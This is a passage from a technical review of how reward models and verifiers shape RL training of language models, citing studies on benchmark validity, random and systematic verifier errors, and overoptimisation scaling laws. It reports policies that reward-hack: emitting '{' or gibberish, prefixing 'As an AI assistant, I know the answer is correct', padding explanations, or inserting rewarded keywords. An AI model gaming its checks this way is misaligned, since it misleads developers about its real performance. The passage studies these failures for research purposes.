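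The researchers took nine reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The starting model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the response the reward model scored highest with another of the 16 drawn at random. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring response more probable relative to the other. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the resulting models.

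The best policy scored 1216 and the untrained model 1178. On the usual scale for such scores, people would prefer the trained model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the untrained model. One of those four was trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model on RM-Bench. Across all nine policies, a higher RewardBench score for the reward model correlated with a worse policy.

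RewardBench may still be useful for separating bad reward models from good ones, since all nine had done well on it. But developers usually have to choose among the good ones, and it may not rank those correctly.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on individual human votes best predicted the quality of the policy it trained. How well it ranked the 20 chatbots that had written the responses had almost no predictive value. A good ranking is therefore weak evidence that the Qwen Team's rubric judge would train a good policy. That judge ranked eight models much as people did but often disagreed with them on individual pages. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

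They report a correlation of 0.77 between their best measurements and human judgments of the trained policies. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 0.95. They also tried 12 metrics across 12 domains, and the highest correlation among many candidates tends to be an overestimate.

Liu and colleagues checked RM-Bench with even fewer reward models. They compared the benchmark scores of four models with the performance of policies trained on them and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07), against 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. Both p-values are consistent with a sample of 12, presumably four models on three kinds of task, and results from the same model aren't independent. This evidence is too weak to support their claim that the benchmark "strongly correlates" with policy performance.

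Malik and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, then had each of 113 reward models select the best response. The correlation between the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the responses they selected was 0.87. Malik and colleagues chose a weak generator because stronger ones produced so many correct responses that the choice of reward model made less difference.

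They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. In the table, a "matching" reward model is one built on a Tulu model and trained on prompts like those in the PPO run.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
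| Nine matching models | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three matching but deliberately bad models | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

(The last two columns use different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.)

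RewardBench 2 identifies very bad reward models, but above a score of about 50 it does almost nothing to distinguish the nine matching models, whose policies all finished within 1.2 points of each other. The three models built on Llama were the best at choosing among 16 responses but nearly useless for PPO. Excluding the three deliberately bad models, the RewardBench 2 scores of the other 14 have a correlation of about −0.7 with PPO results and about +0.7 with best-of-16 results. The original RewardBench does no better, with a correlation of about −0.8 with PPO, so the negative result in PPE was probably not a fluke.

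Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share its lineage with the policy. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, rather than use that reward model directly. This is sensible advice, but the evidence on lineage comes from three reward models with the same base. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu are also closely related, since both come from the same pretrained model. In PPE, the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B shared the policy's lineage but did not improve the policy, while InternLM2-7B-Reward, from an unrelated family, improved it by 26 points. Perhaps lineage matters less in DPO, where the reward model only sorts responses that the starting model has already written.

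The most recent validation is also the weakest. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy on their benchmark and by the quality of the policies they produced, using a policy with only 0.5 billion parameters. The Spearman correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, about one random ordering in four would reach 0.37 or higher. Two earlier personalised benchmarks had lower correlations for PPO (0.03 and 0.14), but six models are too few to establish the difference. Ma and colleagues call their rankings statistically robust because each model's accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs per subject, but this makes the accuracies precise without adding reward models to the correlation.

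### What correct rankings leave out

Accuracy and best-of-N selection depend only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 would change neither, but it can change training a great deal, because training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

PPO for language models usually maximises the score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. For a given prompt, the policy that does this best gives each output a probability proportional to

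(starting probability) × e^(score/β).

Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05. Suppose a policy trained with this penalty starts out equally likely to write each of the three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation scores 0.01 higher than its one-word corruption, so it ends up only e^0.2, or about 1.2, times as probable as the corruption. The long wrong explanation scores 0.18 higher than the correct one, so it ends up e^3.6, or about 37, times as probable as the correct one. A benchmark would count the first comparison as right and the second as wrong.

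A reward model can be accurate and still provide little training signal if its scores barely vary across the outputs the policy produces. Razin and colleagues examined this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). According to Malik and colleagues' summary of the finding, both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of the scores it gives to a policy's outputs for one prompt affect training. Because the variance depends on the policy's outputs, the same reward model could work well for training one policy and poorly for another. GRPO partly avoids the problem by dividing each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. But if the scores in a group are almost identical, the differences GRPO enlarges may be mostly noise.

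RewardBench 2 takes some account of the size of score differences. Its "ties" category has only 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On these, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it gets more credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Average accuracy also gives little weight to rare mistakes at the top of the reward scale, which are the ones that optimisation exploits. A reward model could be perfect except that it gives its highest score to one kind of bad response. If such responses make up 1% of the bad responses in a benchmark, its accuracy is 99%. If they also make up 1% of a policy's outputs, best-of-16 will select one 15% of the time and best-of-100 will select one 63% of the time. Training could make nearly all of the policy's outputs responses of this kind.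 Frick and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem on a set of programming problems, where many reward models chose worse responses as the number of candidates grew.

Finally, the responses in a benchmark mostly come from models other than the policy in training. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, so a reward model's score depends partly on which models wrote the test responses. They reduced this bias by drawing responses from 20 models, but that doesn't make the responses resemble those of any particular policy, especially after training has changed what that policy writes.

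### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, measured the accuracy of several mathematics verifiers, used some of them to train policies, and then attacked the verifiers. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four training datasets and had GPT-4o judge whether each matched the reference answer. Two people checked 200 of these judgements and agreed closely with GPT-4o. When a rule-based verifier accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but these verifiers recognised only 86% of correct answers on average.

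The researchers therefore added a language model to recheck answers that the rules rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with four versions of this setup. Precision and recall (the share of correct answers accepted) in the table cover only the answers that the rules had rejected. The last two columns give the policy's average score on six mathematics tests at its best point in training, as graded by a rule-based checker and by GPT-4o, respectively.

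| Second opinion from | Precision | Recall | Policy, graded by rules | Policy, graded by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none accepted | 0 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 0.73 | 0.62 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.8 | 60.0 |

Adding a model verifier to the rules improved the policy by about three points, or about two when GPT-4o did the grading. The model verifier's accuracy made no visible difference. General-verifier was far more accurate than the off-the-shelf DeepSeek model, but the policy trained with it did slightly worse, by a margin that could easily be noise in single runs. One likely reason is that the rules had already settled most cases, so a large difference in accuracy on the rest changed overall accuracy only slightly.

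The fine-tuned verifier's 58.1 comes from the best point in the run, before training collapsed. After about 450 iterations, the verifier's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy did not, and accuracy on the tests then fell. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted in place of an answer. The off-the-shelf model, which was less accurate, showed no such divergence.

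The averages also make the fine-tuning look better than it was. On DeepscaleR, the policy's training dataset, fine-tuning raised the verifier's recall from 0.50 to 0.58 but lowered its precision from 0.70 to 0.69, so it accepted more correct answers and also more wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues then wrote 13 kinds of fake answer and tried them on about 471 problems. An opening such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct" fooled the off-the-shelf verifier 21.7% of the time and the fine-tuned one 35.0%. Empty symbols such as "{" fooled them 23.6% and 29.5% of the time. Gibberish fooled the fine-tuned verifier less often than the off-the-shelf one, 10.6% against 20.8%, although the policy had used gibberish to fool the fine-tuned one in training. A developer couldn't have predicted from these attack rates which verifier would fail. Both had serious flaws, and chance may have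 decided which policy found one first.

A verifier can be both accurate and resistant to attack. xVerify-3B had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78, and none of the six main attacks fooled it more than 1.1% of the time. It gives its verdict without writing reasoning first, and Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives an attacker something to disrupt. Still, prepared attacks are an easier test than training, in which the policy can find attacks that nobody thought to include.

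## How different kinds of verifier error act during training

A verifier that errs at random can still train a good policy, because random errors tend to cancel out over many outputs. If the errors follow a pattern, the policy may learn it. Two verifiers with the same error rates can therefore train very different policies.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts every incorrect output with the same probability and rejects every correct output with the same probability. Let the true reward be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. An incorrect output's average score is then the false positive rate, and a correct output's is higher by *J*:

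expected proxy reward = false positive rate + *J* × true reward.

The training program compares each score with the group's mean. The false positive rate adds the same amount to every expected score, so it drops out:

expected (score − group mean) = *J* × (true reward − mean true reward of the group).

Random errors therefore weaken the signal but don't reverse it, as long as *J* is positive. On MATH-500, the rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives has a *J* of 0.90. The model judge with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives has a *J* of 0.50, so it would provide about half the signal of a perfect verifier if its errors were random.

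GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the scores. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of a correct output then exceeds that of an incorrect one by *J*/σ. Since σ depends on how many outputs the verifier accepts, the same verifier can provide a different share of a perfect verifier's signal on easy problems than on hard ones. The table applies the formula to the two MATH-500 verifiers, assuming large groups.

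| Share of outputs that are correct | Perfect verifier | Rule-based checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

The judge's false positives make scores on the harder problem vary for reasons unrelated to correctness. The judge keeps half of the perfect verifier's signal when half the outputs are correct, but less than a third when only a tenth are.

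To work out where training ends up, Rad and colleagues treat it as a continuous process. In the simplest case, if *p* is the probability that the policy answers a prompt incorrectly,

rate of change of *p* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate. The other factors are all positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction. If *J* is positive, *p* falls towards 0, however noisy the verifier is. If *J* is 0, *p* has no tendency to move, and if *J* is negative the policy gets steadily worse. On this account, noise affects how fast a policy learns but not how good it eventually becomes. A *J* of 0.5 would roughly double the number of training steps.

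The analysis has two exceptions. A policy that never answers a prompt correctly can't improve on that prompt, because the verifier has no correct output to reward. With a KL penalty, *p* settles where the effect of the reward balances the pull towards the starting policy. A lower *J* weakens the effect of the reward, so noise also lowers the final accuracy.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and reversing some of the verdicts at random. The starting model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The last column averages five runs.

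| *J* | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of *J* predicted the direction correctly. But the runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they don't show whether a noisy verifier eventually trains an equally good policy.

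At a *J* of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The *J*/σ formula explains this better than the result Rad and colleagues link it to, which is that mistakes die out faster late in training if the verifier has no false negatives. That result predicts that the verifier without false negatives would do better, but it did worse. Under the formula, if 10% of outputs are correct, the advantage gap is 0.7 for the verifier with false positives and 1.8 for the one with false negatives. The difference is smaller in the groups of eight that the experiment used, because most groups would contain no accepted output under the 70% false negative rate. The push towards correct outputs would still be about a quarter stronger with false negatives than with false positives.

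The same formula predicts that false negatives do more harm once most outputs are correct. This might be why another study, which Arunkumar and colleagues cite, found that false negatives did more harm on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that many models mostly get right.

Other results are harder to reconcile with *J*. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 even though the verdicts on 40% of the training questions were reversed (a *J* of 0.2), compared with 75.85% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although a *J* of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. In another study, reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is presumably because a group of eight wrong answers gives no training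 signal if the verifier treats them all the same, whether it rejects or accepts them. Accepting one of the eight creates a spurious signal, which GRPO enlarges.

The effect of random errors also depends on the training algorithm. A third study found that they lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points when training used a KL penalty but no clipping (a limit on how far a single update can move the policy). In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

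### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a verifier's errors random if, whatever the question, all correct outputs are equally likely to be rejected and all incorrect outputs are equally likely to be accepted. Systematic errors depend on a particular feature, such as a keyword or a format, which the policy may learn to produce or avoid. An exploitable false positive is therefore a systematic error.

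The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these perfectly, so the researchers could build errors into a verifier and still track the policy's true accuracy. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. With flawed verifiers, the policy reached a similar accuracy later, levelled off at a lower one, or collapsed.

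| Error built into the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse |

The false negatives mostly did no lasting harm, since a policy can avoid a rejected format and still answer correctly. Even the verifier that rejected answers written in English merely slowed training, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. But if a verifier rejects every answer in one subject, the policy can't avoid the error and gets no useful signal in that subject.

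False positives were more damaging. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the right number, its false positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every output then got full marks, so the policy stopped improving, although it didn't get worse at arithmetic.

Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% for the policy rewarded for "Certainly" and 0.6% for the one rewarded for "python", against 85.6% with a perfect verifier. The first policy started with the keyword and then mostly did the sum correctly. The second wrote Python-like code, which it couldn't run, and made up the result. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, when the answer is 79.637.

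Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a feature's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give outputs containing the feature. Suppose 20% of a policy's outputs are correct, so a perfect verifier would give correct outputs an advantage of +2 and incorrect ones −0.5. A phrase then has a conditional advantage of −0.25 if 10% of the outputs containing it are correct, and +0.5 if 40% are.

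The researchers then ran separate training runs in which the verifier accepted any output containing a particular three-token phrase. Phrases that were common at the start caused collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and tended to cause a plateau if it was positive. Less common phrases became more frequent if their conditional advantage was positive, because the policy learned them along with correct answers. If it was negative, they faded away, because training towards correct answers also trained the policy away from the phrase. The researchers chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's outputs, so even the less common ones weren't very rare.

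A verifier with a lower error rate can also produce a worse policy. The researchers halved the range accepted by the verifier that allowed nearby numbers, so that it accepted only numbers above the right answer, or only numbers below it. This must lower the initial false positive rate, yet the resulting policies were worse, especially with OLMo. Accepting errors on only one side teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate, whereas accepting them on both sides leaves it centred on the right answer.

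Training can collapse even when *J* is not negative. The verifier that accepted "python" also accepted every correct answer, so its *J* was one minus its false positive rate and could never fall below 0. The analysis by Rad and colleagues would predict that learning stops, at worst, but it assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any incorrect output. That assumption was false here, and it is false of many model judges, which accept some trivial responses whatever the question.

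All of these errors were artificial, and the task was simple arithmetic. The experiments show which outcomes are possible, but not how often real verifiers cause each one.

### How acceptance can rise while correctness falls

Moya and colleagues analyse verifiers like the "python" one, which accept every correct output and some incorrect ones. If *a* is the share of outputs the verifier accepts, and *h* is the share of accepted outputs that are incorrect, then

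share of outputs that are correct = *a* × (1 − *h*).

Suppose *a* rises from 50% to 80% while *h* rises from 30% to 60%. The reward rises by more than half, but the share of correct outputs falls from 35% to 32%.

Whether *h* grows depends on how the model's parameters link different kinds of output. Let *s*(correct), *s*(error) and *s*(rejected) be the directions in which a small change to the parameters most increases the log-probability of correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. Moya and colleagues show that *h* grows exactly when

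(*s*(error) − *s*(correct)) · (*s*(correct) − *s*(rejected)) + *h* × |*s*(error) − *s*(correct)|² > 0.

The term containing *h* is never negative. Accepted errors earn reward in proportion to their share, so training pushes towards them more strongly as the policy produces more of them. The other term is positive if changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. It can also be negative enough that errors become a smaller share of the outputs the verifier accepts.

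In simulations with a simple policy, the outcome depended on how common accepted errors were at the start. When they made up 10% of accepted outputs, both reward and correctness rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct outputs, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected outputs. If the model reproduced that mixture, *J* was about 0.57 at the start. After 20 rounds of training against the verifier, it accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs, but only 2.2% of all outputs were correct. The experiment confirms that a positive *J* doesn't prevent this failure,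 though most policies don't start out making an accepted error as often as they answer correctly.

Errors can also spread between prompts. If they don't, there's a theoretical reason to expect *h* to stay constant for a given prompt. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy reweights outputs only by their scores. A correct output and a wrongly accepted one have the same score, so their relative probabilities don't change.

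In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show how training on many prompts can break this rule. Their policy had only about 100,000 parameters and answered 64 single-digit multiplication questions. Each question had 100 possible answers, so the researchers could compute every probability exactly. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer, without changing the false positive rate.

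Suppose the verifier accepts "97" for some questions and rejects it for the rest. Training on a question where it accepts "97" makes the policy more likely to give that answer, including on other questions, because all questions share the policy's parameters. Training on a question where it rejects "97" has the opposite effect. The size of each effect depends on how often the policy already answers that question with "97".

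Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of what the verifier accepted, averaged over the questions. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when every question had its own wrong answer, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 questions shared one wrong answer, the share was 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%. But the share in the second case ranged from 2% to 56% between runs, and the median run finished below the starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, the shared error clearly grew, to about 73% of accepted answers, while errors specific to one question still shrank. When each question had its own copy of the model, the number of questions sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

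In a real language model, a shared error would more likely be a habit, such as a stock opening phrase, than an identical answer. Nobody has yet measured this effect in such a model. The researchers also planted the errors before training.

### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact reward

Arunkumar and colleagues tried to predict the effects of a flawed verifier before training on it. In their access-control task, the true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that bear on the decision, with recall, the share of the deciding features that the explanation cites. (It also subtracts penalties for excessive length and a wrong decision.)

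They built seven kinds of flawed verifier and audited most of them on explanations written to a formula, so that some were accurate, some incomplete and some padded with extra features. They mainly measured selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards. Ties count as half, so a verifier that can't tell the two apart has a selection error of 0.5.

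They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on each verifier for 150 steps. Its true reward started at 0.731. In the table, two values separated by "and" come from two runs. The last column counts steps in which the policy learned nothing because all the explanations in a group got the same score.

| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training | Steps without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
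| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 | 11 and 24 |
| Outcome-only: checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency: checks that the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 | 68 and 51 |
| Recall-only: ignores irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Noise: misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise: misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 | 0 |
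| Noise: misreads 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse: confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 | 9 and 12 |
| Out of date: lacks one access rule | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875 and 0.840 | 16 and 4 |
| Model judge: Claude Haiku reads the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

The policy trained on the sufficiency verifier learned to pad its explanations and reached a score of 0.940. The recall-only verifier also does not penalize padding, and the policy trained on it also cited more and more features, ending with a score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

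The outcome-only verifier had by far the worst selection error but caused less damage than these two. The model already gave the right decision in every explanation, so every score was 1 almost immediately and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Its true reward hardly changed, but in one replication an outcome-only run lost as much true reward as a sufficiency run while its score stayed at the maximum.

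A large error in the scores can be harmless if the ranking is right. The out-of-date verifier scored explanations roughly 0.3 too low on average, yet policies trained with it were about as good as those trained on the exact reward. The model judge also did well because, according to the audit, it mostly ranked explanations correctly. Before training, the researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit this judge because it scored the starting model's explanations too generously. The result comes from a single run with one judge, so it is weak evidence that model judges are safe in general.

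Selection error doesn't put the verifiers in order of damage by itself. Arunkumar and colleagues got a better fit with

damage = *b* × selection error × share of steps with a signal,

where damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward. They found a *b* of 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. For the first sufficiency run, this gives about 1.81 × 0.208 × 0.55, or 0.21, and the measured damage was 0.20. For the outcome-only run it gives 0.08, about half the measured damage. But the researchers chose the two values of *b* to fit these same 13 runs, so the close match for sufficiency isn't a successful prediction.

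The replications, which were a better test, did not reproduce the values of *b*. With different software, the fitted values were 0.57 and 0.18, about a third and a quarter of the originals. The original sufficiency runs lost 0.218 on average, while the ten replications lost between 0.017 and 0.096. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether the size of the trained part of the model, numerical precision or the amount of training explained the difference, and none did. The general pattern held up better. Verifiers that overrated explanations still did more damage for a given selection error, but the interval around the estimated ratio of 3.2 ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

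One replication suggests that a more competent policy may be easier to corrupt. When extra initial training raised Phi-3.5-mini's starting true reward from 0.672 to 0.764, the damage from the sufficiency verifier rose from 0.017 to 0.087. No model in the study had more than about 4 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a much stronger one.

The task is also very narrow, and most explanations that people care about have no exact reward. Even on this task, the combined score for precision and recall can favor padded explanations. When the researchers tested the trained models on real access rules, the model that padded its explanations had the highest combined score, 0.779, because citing nearly everything gave it a recall of 0.965. Training on the real rules was inconclusive because the task was too easy for the model to learn much from any verifier.

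### What an audit before training can predict

An audit of a verifier can predict how much undeserved reward a policy will collect without predicting whether the policy gets worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. Before training, the audit estimated how leaky each task's tests were. The estimates for different model families correlated at 0.69 to 0.75, so an audit with one family is fairly informative about another. Arunkumar and colleagues report that the audit predicted how often the verifier later rewarded wrong programs. Yet, according to Gupta and Joshi, the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points and changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

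A possible explanation is that a wrong program that passes one task's tests is usually useless on other tasks. Li and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it on the programming data. Their multiplication experiment does show why an audit should check which errors a verifier makes as well as how many. They started with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers to every question, one shared by all the questions and one specific to each. They then removed either the shared error or the specific ones, and either change fixed the same number of wrong verdicts. Policies trained after removing the shared error were more accurate than those trained after removing the specific ones, by 8 points at the lower learning rate and 38 points at the higher one. The verifier's own reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer monitoring only that reward would have missed the difference in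 accuracy.

A developer can estimate the danger of a particular false positive by sampling outputs from the starting policy, counting how often the wrongly rewarded feature appears and checking whether the outputs containing it tend to be correct. This requires reliable labels and knowing which feature to look for. If a feature appears in only one output in 10,000, an audit of 1,000 outputs will miss it about 90% of the time. But a training run as long as those of Egashira and colleagues produces 128,000 outputs, so the policy would produce the feature about 13 times even if training never made it more common.

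Chance limits what any audit can predict about a single run. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained a policy on mathematics problems ten times against the same model judge. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty outputs.

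## What happens to true quality as optimisation increases

Plotting true quality against optimisation pressure requires reliable scores for many outputs at many levels of pressure, and comparing verifiers requires a separate curve for each. Collecting these scores from humans would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true quality.

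### A large reward model in place of the truth

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" model. A language model wrote pairs of responses to ordinary instructions, and the gold model marked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers set aside a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-N or PPO, and logged the proxy's and the gold model's scores throughout. The gold scores did not influence the policy.

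One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table gives some responses to it that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected.

| N | Selected response, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

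Gold scores for a single prompt jump around like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues plotted them against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, where log is the natural logarithm. Best-of-1,000 is therefore about 5.9 nats from the start and best-of-60,000 about 10. The average gain in gold score was close to

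best-of-N: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is how quickly optimisation improves the policy at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

The gain given by the best-of-N formula, α*d* − β*d*², reaches its maximum of α²/(4β) at *d* = α/(2β). At twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, the gain is back to zero. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about best-of-1,400. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and the decline after it is more gradual.

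Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula has not been tested this way, and it can't be right near the start of optimisation because its slope there is infinite.

Ordinary noise in the proxy wouldn't make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with an average of zero. Then

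expected true reward = proxy score × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of any rise in the proxy score is a rise in true quality. Optimisation then improves quality less than it appears to but never reduces it, much as random verdict errors slow training without reversing it. True quality falls only if errors get worse among the outputs that optimisation favours. For example, if longer answers are better across the proxy's training data, the proxy might learn to reward length and keep rewarding it well after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues think that errors of this kind account for most of β, which got smaller as the proxies got larger.

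More training data also helped, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit, whatever the proxy's size. A KL penalty made reinforcement learning stop earlier but didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to make the same progress, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

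In some cases KL gives almost no warning. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions, whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01 nats. That is a difference of only 14 answers, but after the full 476 steps the damage was unmistakable. On 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, and the answers contained more citations and legal jargon. (Training software often logs KL per token. If it did so here, the divergence for a whole answer would be much larger.)

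True quality also rises and then falls when there is no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts using DPO and two similar methods, which learn directly from preferences. They used GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. With loose limits on KL, the models peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in *d*, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, fitted them about equally well. The evidence for the rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula.

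### Whether the curve has to turn down

True quality doesn't always rise and then fall when the proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, drawing more samples in best-of-N can't lower the expected quality, because best-of-N depends only on how outputs rank. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, so it can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the last case, a developer who stopped at the early drop would miss the later improvement.

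With best-of-N, true quality at large N depends on which outputs get the highest scores. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and a verifier's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. A correct answer outscores an incorrect one 67% of the time, so the verifier would look passable on a benchmark, and best-of-2 raises accuracy from 50% to 59%. But among answers that score above 5, incorrect ones outnumber correct ones by about 200 to 1. As N grows, nearly every selected answer will score above 5, and accuracy will fall towards zero.

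*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this effect on problems with checkable answers and reports reward hacking on some datasets but not others. Correctness on these problems doesn't depend on a gold model's scores, so the fall in true quality can't be just an artefact of using a gold model.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

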